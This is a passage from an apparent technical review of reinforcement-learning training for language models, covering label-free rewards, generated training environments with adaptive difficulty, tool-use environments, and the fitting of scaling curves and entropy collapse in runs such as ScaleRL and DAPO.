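In results that Gupta and Joshi cite, the ordinary average ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 69% for a model used as a grader and 61% for fixed rules. These results come from a static test, and a reward that ranks finished answers well can still fail once a policy trains against it.

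Without a reference answer, the trainer can reward agreement with the model's own majority answer. These rewards are correct more often than the majority answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong attempts also differed from the wrong majority answer and so rightly earned no reward. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. In longer training on larger sets of problems, it eventually made the model confident in wrong answers. When the trainer accepted a majority answer only if a computer could prove it in the formal language Lean, the average score on nine tests was 35.40, against 35.56 for training with the correct answers.

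Majority voting needs short answers that can agree. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, instead reward the shape of the reasoning. Their program groups a solution's sentences by similarity and draws a link between two groups whenever one follows the other. It then computes

$$R = \frac{C}{2} + \frac{1}{1+L}$$

where $C$ measures how densely neighboring groups connect and $L$ is the average number of links between two groups. Three groups that all connect to one another earn the full reward of 1, and three groups in a row earn 0.43. Whether the answer is right makes no difference.

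With GRPO on Qwen3-4B, this reward raised the average over four mathematics tests from 64.5% to 72.2%. A reward for correct answers gave 71.7%, one based on majority voting 71.1%, and one for consistent output 71.5%. These four rewards are very different, yet their results are within about a point of one another. This resembles the results of Shao and colleagues, and the model is again from the Qwen family. The shape of the reasoning may carry useful information, or nearly any reward may bring out abilities Qwen3-4B already has.

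On open-ended tasks such as writing and planning, the same method raised the model's average score on WildBench by about 30% with GRPO and 35% with PPO. It also beat DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses. WildBench also uses a language model to score responses, so these gains depend on a judge that may have the same faults as the judges used in training.

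## Experiments that change the environments

A grader can only score what the environment lets the model do. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the model has to find the number closest to 8 in a sorted list that it cannot see. One tool gives the target and the length of the list, another returns the number at any position the model names, and a third submits the answer. If the list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20, the model can look at the first three positions and submit 9.

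The designer of such an environment makes five choices, and each affects what the model has to learn:

- What the model observes. If it saw the whole list at the start, it would not need the tools.
- Which actions exist. A tool that returned the closest number would leave nothing to work out.
- How actions change the state. Looking at a number changes nothing, but canceling an order in a shop's database can make a later step impossible.
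- How long an attempt may last. With a list of 1,000 numbers and no limit, the model can look at every one. With a limit of about a dozen looks, it has to halve the list each time.
- How the grader checks success. Here the right number earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

One study changed what the model could observe, but it also changed other parts of the training. Most experiments on environments instead vary how hard the tasks are and how many different environments the model trains in, which are easier to adjust.

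### Programs that generate problems

The easiest environments to vary are programs that write problems of one kind and check the answers. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 of them, in areas such as algebra, logic, graphs and games. The model reads a problem and writes one response, so its actions don't change the environment. Each program can generate virtually unlimited problems. Difficulty settings control features such as the length of a word to spell backward. Structural settings change the form of the problem, for example the number of dimensions, and stylistic settings change only its presentation, for example the variable names.

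Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 such environments by hand for *RLVE*, many of them adapted from programming competitions. A competitor would write a program to solve the problem, but the model has to work out the answer without running code. The environment can run code to compute the correct answer and check the model's answer against it.

In some environments, a program can create and check problems without solving them. For an integration problem, it writes a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative. It then differentiates the model's answer and checks that the result matches that derivative. For a Sudoku, it removes numbers from a completed grid and accepts any solution that obeys the rules. Problems like these can be much harder to solve than to check.

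Many of the environments give partial credit. In sorting, the reward is the share of numbers in the right place, raised to the tenth power. An answer with 90% of the numbers in place earns 0.35, and one with 50% earns 0.001.

### Difficulty that rises with the model

A fixed set of problems gives less and less signal as the model masters it. *RLVE*, which appeared at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, deals with this by raising the difficulty of each environment separately. Every environment has levels numbered from 0. In sorting, a problem at level $d$ has roughly $3 \times 1.1^d$ numbers, which is 3 at level 0 and 20 at level 20. The rule works like this:

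1. Training starts with level 0 only.
2. The program draws the level of each new problem at random from the current range.
3. It counts the attempts at the highest level in the range. Once there are at least 128, it works out the share that were correct.
4. If the share is 90% or more, it adds the next level. Either way, the count starts again.
5. The range never holds more than four levels, so the easiest one drops out as a new one comes in.

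The range of levels never moves back down. At a pass rate of 90%, a group of 16 attempts includes at least one failure 81% of the time, so a level usually still provides a training signal when the rule moves the range past it.

To test the rule, Zeng and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on sorting alone and on multiplication alone, comparing rising difficulty with three fixed ranges. With levels 0 to 1, the model mastered every problem, so none gave a signal any longer and progress stopped. With levels 0 to 100, some problems always gave a signal, but most did not. In sorting, this is because a level 100 problem has about 41,000 numbers under the formula, five times the number of tokens the model could write in one response. Rising difficulty did about as well as the fixed range of 0 to 20 or better, even though that range nearly matched the levels in the test, an advantage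 a developer would not normally have.

The rule matters more when a model trains in many environments at once, because level 5 means something different in each. Zeng and colleagues trained four models jointly in 256 environments. After 400 steps, the highest level reached ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. Using a fixed range of levels 0 to 20 in every environment gave worse results than the rule for all four models.

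That range was a weak baseline, though, because 8 of its 21 levels were harder than any the models reached under the rule. The experiment shows that using one range for every environment is wasteful, but a separate fixed range for each environment might have done nearly as well, so it doesn't show that difficulty has to change during training. Finding 256 such ranges by hand would be impractical, which is the main argument for an automatic rule.

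Stojanovski and colleagues ran a smaller test on spelling words backward. One run started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever its success rate over 20 steps passed 70%. The other drew words of all lengths from the start. The first run learned faster and finished with a higher success rate, even on the longest words.

### More attempts, more tasks or more environments

A developer can use extra compute for more attempts at each task, more tasks of the same kind, or new kinds of environment. More attempts raise the chance of a rare success. More tasks help prevent overfitting to a small set, which happened in the long GRPO run by Yue and colleagues. New kinds of environment require different methods.

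Generated problems make it possible to separate the second from the third, because one environment never runs out of new problems. Zeng and colleagues trained the same four models in 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with each larger set containing the smaller ones and multiplication as the single environment. All four models were more accurate with each larger set when tested in 50 environments that no run had used. One of the four came straight from pretraining, one had gone through SFT, and two had already had reinforcement learning. Endless new multiplication problems therefore did not replace new kinds of problem. There was only one set of each size, so part of the difference between the smaller sets may come from which environments were in them.

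Two larger runs used all 400 environments. The first started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model from the prolonged ProRL training described earlier, which had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours. Another 1,100 GPU hours in the new environments raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points, while 3,600 more GPU hours on the original tasks raised it by 0.49. The original tasks received more compute, so compute cannot explain the larger gain in the new environments. However, a different team ran the continued training on the original tasks, so the runs being compared may have differed in more than their tasks.

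The second run is better controlled. Zeng and colleagues took OpenThinker3-1.5B, a model that had gone through SFT but no reinforcement learning on reasoning, and trained copies with identical settings for the same number of steps. Although the 400 environments were not written with the evaluation tests in mind, the copy trained in them finished about two points above the copy trained on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. It led in programming, logic and most of the mathematics tests, and the two copies scored similarly on AIME.

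### Environments that models write

Writing 400 environments by hand took a lot of expert work. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write them, but the instructions the models wrote were sometimes ambiguous, their generators were unreliable, and their checkers mishandled unexpected answers. Two later projects automate the work and rely on strict tests to remove bad environments.

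*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) builds environments from programming-competition problems, which come with correct solutions. A language model, GLM-4.6, writes a program that generates random inputs of any requested size, and the existing solutions supply the answers. The researchers keep only problems with a single correct answer. To catch faulty generators, they check that several independent solutions agree on the generated inputs. They also require answers to vary across inputs of the same size, since otherwise the model being trained could earn reward by always giving the same one. The 4,973 original problems yielded 2,739 environments.

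Their rule for difficulty can move in both directions. If $a_t$ is the share of correct attempts in an environment at step $t$ and $\tau$ is the target share, then

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + \beta(a_t - \tau)$$

where $\beta$ sets the speed and $d$ stays between zero and the environment's top level. If the model forgets a skill, the problems get easier again.

SCALER keeps 64 environments in use at a time. It replaces one when its difficulty has not risen over the last 10 steps, when every attempt has failed for 5 steps, or when it has stayed at its top level for 5 steps. A replaced environment can return later. Difficulty also stops rising when it has settled at the right level, so the rule favors variety over further practice and sometimes removes environments that still give a signal.

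After training with SCALER, the pretrained model Qwen3-4B averaged 54.3% on five tests, compared with 52.0% and 51.1% after training on two fixed mathematics datasets under what Xu and colleagues describe as comparable budgets. SCALER did worse on MATH-500, scoring 84.4% against 86.2% and 86.6% for the fixed datasets. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, SCALER's average lead was only about one point. Average scores rose as the number of environments grew from 8 to 64, 512 and 2,739. Choosing difficulty at random or switching off the replacement rule lowered average scores.

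Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Build the Environment*, go further with a method called EvoEnv. The model in training writes the environments itself, starting from ten examples, and also learns to solve the problems they generate. This works because writing a program that computes an answer can be easier than working out the answer in words. But a model that sets its own problems could also make them trivial or wrong, so each new environment has to pass four checks:

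1. Automatic tests confirm that the code runs, that the same random seed always gives the same problem, and that different seeds give different ones. The checker must accept its own reference answer and reject altered or malformed ones.
2. The model reviews the code three times, looking for mistakes such as a program that computes something other than what the problem asks. A single rejection is enough to exclude the environment.
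3. The model tries eight fresh problems once each, and must get at least one right and at least one wrong.
4. The wording and code must not be too similar to those of earlier environments.

The third check is rough, because a model can easily fail eight problems in a row in an environment that would have given a signal later.

Once an environment is in use, its code no longer changes, so the model can earn more reward only by answering better. The model also earns a reward for writing environments, which is higher when the code passes the automatic tests, when the environment is new, and when the model solves about 30% of the environment's problems. The code review does not affect this reward, so training does not directly teach the model to write code that persuades the reviewer. The same model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss its own mistakes, but Shi and colleagues found high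 agreement between its reviews and those of a stronger outside reviewer.

They trained three models for 100 steps each. The table gives average scores in percent over eight tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| What the model trained on | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| Fixed mathematics problems | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
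| Fixed, hand-built environments from RLVE | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| Single problems that the model wrote (R-Zero) | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| Environments that the model wrote (EvoEnv) | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

EvoEnv was the only method that improved all three models. The run on fixed mathematics problems used the same compute as EvoEnv. The run in hand-built environments matched EvoEnv only in the number of steps, and EvoEnv also uses compute to write and test environments.

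The 2.4-point gain for Qwen3-4B-Thinking is less certain than it looks from the averages. About three-fifths of it comes from three tests run only once per model, and on one of those the improvement is a single problem out of 40. The fall from 72.4 to 64.8 is too large to dismiss on those grounds. It shows that this training on fixed problems harmed a strong model, but a harder or more varied fixed set might not have.

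Both parts of the reward for writing environments seem to matter. On the seven tests Shi and colleagues used for this comparison, the full method gained 2.4 points. Removing the reward for validity and difficulty reduced the gain to 0.5, and removing the reward for novelty instead reduced it to 0.6.

The training score was a poor guide to progress in these runs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on its training problems fell from 0.88 to 0.61 because the problems kept getting harder. Over the same 100 steps, its accuracy in 50 RLVE environments it had not trained in rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. In the run with fixed environments, the training score was steady and accuracy stayed near 72%.

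### Environments with tools

In the environments above, the model writes one response to each problem. Du, Gong and colleagues built CodeGym, the source of the hidden list, to train models that act over many turns. To make each environment, a language model takes a coding problem and its solution and turns pieces of the solution into tools. It then writes up to ten programs that try to solve the task using only those tools. If none passes all the tests, the task may be impossible, so Du, Gong and colleagues discard the environment. They also discard environments that crash or run too long.

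The researchers also removed tasks that needed fewer than 10 or more than 256 tool calls, and tasks that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved more than once in four attempts. About 13,000 environments and 80,000 tasks remained, with an average of 44 calls per task. Training on this filtered set worked better than training on the full set.

GRPO in these environments raised the same 32-billion-parameter model's success rate in unseen CodeGym environments from 30.1% to 81.0%. Du, Gong and colleagues also tested the trained model on tau-Bench, in which a model handles customer requests for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Its score rose from 26.8% to 31.2% on the airline tasks and from 41.4% to 54.4% on the shop tasks. Nothing in CodeGym resembles the airline tasks, so the model must have learned something more general about using tools. The researchers noticed that it planned further ahead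 before acting.

They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 10,000 ideal solutions raised success in unseen CodeGym environments to 65.6% but lowered the average on six tests outside CodeGym from 42.3% to 41.3%. Fine-tuning on 10,000 successful attempts by a stronger model raised that average to 47.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 49.6%. The last two results are close, and the two methods didn't use equal data or compute, because the reinforcement learning run made about 410,000 attempts of its own.

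CodeGym's tools mostly look things up or calculate. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents 191 environments whose tools also change a database, for example by sending a message or deleting a file. Language models plan each environment's data, rules and tools and write them as a program. One model then sends 100 test calls, including deliberately invalid ones, and another judges whether the program responded properly. The researchers discard any environment that passes fewer than 85% of the tests.

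For each task, a language model lists conditions that the database should meet at the end, and the reward is the share of those conditions met. This gives credit for any sequence of actions that works, and for partly finished tasks. Song and colleagues report clear improvements for Qwen3 models on three tests of tool use. They trained the models with SFT on a larger model's attempts in 140 of the environments and with reinforcement learning in the other 51, so the final models also benefited from imitation.

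### Searching a whole database or a small extract

*Interactive Structured Environment Scaling for Large Language Model Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) changes what the model can observe. Its environment, RISE, is built on Freebase, a database of about 950 million facts about people, places and things. The model asks for facts in ordinary language, up to 16 times per question, and follows links from one entry to the next. A correct answer earns the main reward only if it appeared in the search results, so the model gains little by answering from memory.

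Earlier projects had given the model a small extract of the database for each question. In one published set, the median extract held 4,415 facts, and the set's makers had built each extract around the correct answer. Yu and colleagues showed that this makes the answer easier to find, even without looking at the question. They ranked the entries in each extract by their number of links, and a correct answer was among the top ten for 33% of questions. Ten random entries would include one 0.2% of the time.

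The table compares RISE with KG-R1, an earlier method that trains on extracts. All the runs start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the figures are percentages of questions answered correctly. The training questions came from the same sources as WebQSP and CWQ, while GrailQA covers parts of the database that the training questions did not.

| Training | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts (KG-R1) | 82.4 | 65.6 | 62.4 |
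| Full database, no cold start | 78.4 | 63.3 | 59.2 |
| Full database, cold start, questions in random order | 84.1 | 79.4 | 64.6 |
| Full database, cold start, adaptive choice of questions | 92.4 | 85.4 | 86.2 |

The complete method performs far better than KG-R1, but the full database alone does not explain the lead. Without a cold start, the model trained on the full database did worse than KG-R1 on all three tests. The cold start consisted of 4,006 successful searches by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the gain on GrailQA came from how the trainer chose questions.

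That choice matters because so few questions give a signal. Yu and colleagues estimate that, with groups of eight and questions in random order, 64% of them would give none. They sorted the questions into four levels by structure, from single facts to comparisons, and measured how useful each level currently was. For a question with pass rate $p$, the measure is

$$v = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.6 at 10%, and 0 when every attempt has the same result. If $Q_k$ is the recent average of $v$ for level $k$, the trainer picks that level with probability proportional to $e^{Q_k/0.4}$. The most useful level can therefore come up at most about 12 times as often as the least useful one.

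Four runs used the same 28,215 questions in different orders after the same cold start. The average score over six tests was 64.9% with the hardest level first, 66.4% in random order, 70.7% with the easiest level first, and 71.4% with the adaptive rule. This is a cleaner test of difficulty than the RLVE comparisons because all four runs used the same questions. Most of the benefit came from starting with easy questions, and the adaptive rule added 0.7 points.

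Each run lasted 440 steps, but the adaptive run used more compute because its attempts were longer. By the end, it used about 7,400 tokens of reasoning and made 8.3 searches per attempt, compared with about 4,200 tokens and about 5.4 searches in the random-order run. The longer attempts may be part of what the model usefully learned.

### Real, program-built and model-simulated environments

A developer can train an agent on a real system, on a program that imitates one, or on a language model that generates the system's replies. Song and colleagues compare the three by judgment rather than measurement, and mostly favor programs like their own. The table combines their comparison with experience from the projects above.

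| Kind | Cost and access | Fidelity | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real system | Access is often restricted, and it is hard to modify or copy | Complete | Timeouts and changes to the system |
| Program | Takes work to build and test, then easy to copy and reset | Includes only what its author thought of | A faulty rule or checker, which fails the same way each time |
| Language model | Needs no building, but every reply requires running a model | Can imitate almost anything, but only on the surface | Invented facts, and replies that contradict earlier ones |

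A simulated shop might confirm a cancellation and later list the same order as active. If such mistakes are random, they should mostly slow learning, as random grading errors do. But a program's mistakes are repeatable, so a policy can learn to exploit them.

Automatic tests leave some of these mistakes in place. EnvScaler can accept an environment that fails 15% of its test calls. If a real attempt made 15 calls and each had a 15% chance of going wrong, all 15 would work as intended only 9% of the time. Most accepted environments are probably better than this, and an agent makes fewer odd calls than a tester does, but the threshold is not strict for long tasks.

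Some environments mix the three kinds. Freebase combines real data with a programmed search tool. In tau-Bench, a program keeps the records and a language model plays the customer.

### Gains outside the training environments

"Unseen" can mean a new problem in a familiar environment, a new environment from the same collection, or a test unrelated to the training. The table compares results near to and far from the training environments, in percent before and after training. Because the models started from different levels, comparing the two results in each row is more useful than comparing rows.

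| Study and starting model | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Du, Gong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Unseen CodeGym environments: 30.1 → 81.0 | Six outside tests: 42.3 → 49.6 |
| Shi and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Unseen RLVE environments: 72.4 → 80.4 | Eight outside tests: 49.2 → 53.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | New WebQSP questions: 42.3 → 92.4 | Six reasoning tests without tools: 28.9 → 51.8 |

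In each study, the gains extended beyond the training environments but shrank as the tasks became less similar to them. The 50 held-out environments in RLVE are similar to the training ones because the same team wrote all 400 in the same style.

Yu and colleagues report a gain of 23 points on tests without tools, but the starting scores look too low. They report 30.2% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, while Stojanovski and colleagues measured 76.2% for the smaller 3-billion-parameter version, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The cold start alone raised the larger model to 58.5%. Part of the gain probably came from learning the expected answer format. Yu and colleagues' result on searching Wikipedia is easier to interpret. Their model had trained only on Freebase, yet it averaged 42.9% on seven sets of questions, compared with 40.6% for the better of two models trained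 to search text. It used the same search commands in both settings, which must have helped the transfer.

In Reasoning Gym, training on algorithmic problems raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. The near-zero starting score in geometry again suggests that the model had trouble with the answer format. Separate training on generated mathematics problems added 0.5 points on GSM8K, which is within the margin of error. On MATH it added 9.7 points for Qwen but only 1.1 for a Llama model of the same size. Qwen models readily improved in mathematics even with random rewards, so the Llama result probably better reflects what models learn from the environments.

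Training in new environments can also weaken existing skills. QwQ-32B, a model already trained heavily for reasoning, gained about five points on both parts of tau-Bench after training in CodeGym, but its score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, fell from 79.9% to 76.6%.

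## Training curves that flatten and training curves that continue

Most of the experiments so far compared models after a set number of steps, often a few hundred. A method that leads at that point may fall behind later. A curve may flatten because the model is close to the best it can do or because the training has broken down. Several teams have tried to settle these questions by fitting a formula to the early part of a curve, then training longer to check the forecast.

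### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) to study how reinforcement learning scales with compute. In most runs, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT on reasoning examples. The reinforcement learning used about 52,000 mathematics problems, usually with 48 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. Every 100 steps, they measured the model's average pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection.

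They describe the resulting curve with a sigmoid:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

Take an invented run with $R_0 = 0.30$, $A = 0.61$, $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}000$ hours:

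| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Share of the eventual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.33 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 0.455 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 0.58 | 91% |
| 200,000 | 0.61 | 99% |

Going from 2,000 to 20,000 hours adds about 13 percentage points, and the next 180,000 hours add less than 3. If $B$ were 2, the model would reach the same level at 20,000 hours that it otherwise reaches at 200,000, but the ceiling would not change.

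To fit the sigmoid to a real run, Khatri and colleagues tried many combinations of ceiling and midpoint, found the best $B$ for each, and kept the curve with the smallest squared error. They left out roughly the first 1,500 hours, about one pass through the problems, because the pass rate climbs quickly then and the sigmoid describes only the training after that.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* combined the settings that did best in shorter tests into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 hours put the ceiling on the pass rate at 0.645, and the rest of the run stayed close to the curve. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the power law's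 ceiling to 0.74 but did not change the sigmoid's.

Little of the gain was left to forecast, though. The fitted values for this run ($B = 1.70$, $C_{\text{mid}}$ about 10,900 hours) imply that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. Similarly, a second forecast, for a larger model called Llama-4 Scout, started from 16,000 hours, with about 90% of the gain already made, and ran to 45,000. These experiments show that the sigmoid can predict where a run will level off once the curve has begun to bend, but not that anyone could have predicted that level after the first few thousand hours.

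### Higher ceilings and faster climbs

Comparing fitted curves lets a developer separate changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help the model reach it sooner. Across three independent runs of ScaleRL, the ceiling varied by up to 0.015 either way, so the team treats differences within 0.02 as noise.

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | $B$ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
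| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Longer responses (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Model size made the biggest difference. Scout passed the smaller model's final level with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Larger batches and longer responses also raised the ceiling, but the model took more than four times as long to make half of its gain. According to the fitted curves, the standard run had made about 70% of its gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, and the large-batch run about 15%. A comparison at that point would probably have favored the standard run, even though its ceiling was lower.

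Computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers, both in the software that generates the attempts and in the software that trains on them, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The two programs compute token probabilities in slightly different ways. GRPO's updates depend on the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each token, so a rounding difference affects the update as if the policy had changed.

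The choice of loss, the formula that turns advantages into an update, had a large effect too. Under GRPO's clipping, a token whose probability has already changed far enough stops contributing to the update. CISPO, the loss used in ScaleRL, keeps every token but caps its weight. It reached a clearly higher ceiling than DAPO's clipped loss. DAPO's ceiling rose and then fell as the team widened the clipping range.

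Other changes mainly affected speed. One let the generating processors switch to each new version of the policy while still generating, instead of waiting for a whole batch to finish. Dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation made little difference, although in the one-logit model it greatly shortened the wait for rare successes. Perhaps rare successes mattered less here because SFT had already given the model a usable starting ability.

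The distinction between ceiling and speed is less clear than this suggests. The team removed one component at a time from the finished ScaleRL recipe and trained each version for 16,000 hours. All the ceilings were within the margin of error, including those of the runs that went back to DAPO's loss or to lower precision. Going back to DAPO's loss mainly slowed improvement, lowering $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. So a change that raises the ceiling by nine points in a weak recipe may not raise it at all in a good one, at least with this model. The precision fix still helped with Scout.

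### Straight lines, and why a short run can't show its ceiling

Papers from 2026 often use a simpler formula, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Shen and colleagues chose it for their chess models because most of their runs ended well before the curve flattened, and the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. In the invented run above, a line through the midpoint rises by 17.8 points per tenfold increase in compute. At 4,000 hours the line gives 0.509 and the sigmoid 0.507, a difference no experiment would detect. At 20,000 hours the line gives 0.63 and the sigmoid 0.58, and at 200,000 hours the line gives 0.81 and the sigmoid 0.61.

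Early data can't settle where the ceiling is either. When $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B = 1$, the sigmoid is close to

$$R \approx R_0 + (A - R_0)\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}$$

so doubling both the possible gain and the midpoint leaves the curve almost unchanged. Compare the invented run with another whose ceiling is 0.92 and whose midpoint is 4,000 hours:

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.61 | Ceiling 0.92 |
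|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.328 | 0.330 |
| 400 | 0.352 | 0.356 |
| 20,000 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

With 1,000 test problems, the differences in the first two rows would be indistinguishable from noise. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, only the runs with the smallest model, at 20 million parameters, were long enough for a reliable sigmoid fit. Pretraining loss predicted the ceilings of those runs, as it did the scores at a fixed amount of compute.

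Cheng and colleagues tested the two formulas by fitting both to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs, then training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the fitted curves were often almost impossible to tell apart. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming began to level off, and the line predicted scores that were increasingly too high. The training differed only in the 5,000 added programming problems, so the team could not have known from the first 200 steps of either run which formula to trust. According to their theory, both formulas fit well because a sigmoid and a straight line each closely approximate how a policy shifts toward valid strategies over a limited stretch of training.

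A third formula has no ceiling below 100% at all. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and tracked $L$, the share of test problems the model fails. They found that

$$\log L = -k \log C + E$$

where $k$ grows with model size, though by less and less beyond 32 billion parameters, and $E$ is a constant for each model. If ten times the compute cuts failures from 60% to 50%, the next tenfold increase cuts them to about 42%. The fit was excellent ($R^2$ above 0.99), values from the smaller models predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn, and the same formula worked for Llama 3. But this is a power law, the kind of formula that wrongly promised Khatri and colleagues a perfect score. A good fit over the range someone has measured says very little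 about where the curve ends.

Forecasts are also worse for ordinary runs than for carefully stabilized ones. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well language models and curve-fitting methods could forecast the rest of a training run. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. A smooth curve fitted in hindsight to a wider set of runs scored 0.90. Forecasters trained on public runs did worse than guessing that the reward would stay at its last value, and none reliably predicted that a run would fail.

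The model's parameters may be easier to forecast than its score. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) split the total change in each weight matrix into independent directions and found that the largest one grew almost linearly during training. By extending that line from early checkpoints, they reached more than 96% of the final performance up to 2.5 times faster. This method saves time on a run of planned length but doesn't predict where the score will stop rising.

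### Repairing a run that had stalled

When a curve flattens early, the cause is often something a developer can fix. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is a good illustration because it applied its repairs one after another. Plain GRPO took the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B from near zero to only 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same model. The team then made five changes:

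| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Leave out attempts cut off by the length limit | 36 | Unstable updates |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | Falling entropy |
| Penalize overlong attempts gradually | 41 | Unstable updates |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | Unstable updates |
| Replace groups that give no signal | 50 | Tasks too easy or too hard |

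Only the first and last changes raised the score by more than one AIME problem. The gain from each change might also differ if they were added in another order. Still, the final recipe beat DeepSeek's result in half as many steps, so the training, rather than a limit of the model, caused the plateau at 30%.

### Falling entropy

Entropy measures how varied the policy's choices are. For a choice among tokens with probabilities $p_i$, it is

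$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats, a 90–10 split gives 0.33, and a certain choice gives 0. Researchers average the entropy over the tokens the model writes.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in run after run, and that performance leveled off as it ran out. They link the two by

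$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. With invented values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, the score is 0.37 at an entropy of 0.5 and 0.48 at 0.1. At zero entropy it is 0.50, the most this run could ever reach. The model in effect trades variety for reward, and by the time entropy is down to 0.1 it has only two points left to buy.

Entropy falls during training because successful attempts consist mostly of tokens the model already favored, and updates make those tokens more likely. If an update raises a token's probability from 90% to 95%, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If it instead raises the 10% alternative to 15%, entropy rises to 0.42, but such updates are less common. In Cui and colleagues' terms, the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage stays mostly positive, so entropy keeps falling. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, describes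 the resulting feedback loop, in which the model explores less, finds fewer new successes, and reinforces an ever narrower set of behaviors. A long cold start can use up much of the entropy before reinforcement learning begins, as it did in Aphale and Liu's experiments.

In one GRPO run in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), entropy was nearly gone by about step 175, and the test score flattened at about the same step. A version that kept entropy stable continued to improve. In *ReLaX*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw entropy drop within the first 50 steps when they trained models that read both images and text. Their remedy rewards variety in the network's internal activity rather than in its word choice, and it raised final performance by about 10% relative to GRPO.

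Clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability, which leaves a rare token much less room to rise than a common one. As a remedy, DAPO raised the upper limit from 20% to 28% and left the lower one unchanged. If every batch pushed a useful token to the limit, its probability would take 22 batches to rise from 1% to 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it, which supports this account.

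Cui and colleagues went after the responsible tokens more directly. Their Clip-Cov method drops a few of the tokens with high covariance from each update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to such tokens. Very few are involved. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which deals with runs that have only a handful of training examples, KL-Cov is set to act on 0.02% of tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the guide to these methods in a widely used training library, gives averages over seven mathematics tests:

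| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
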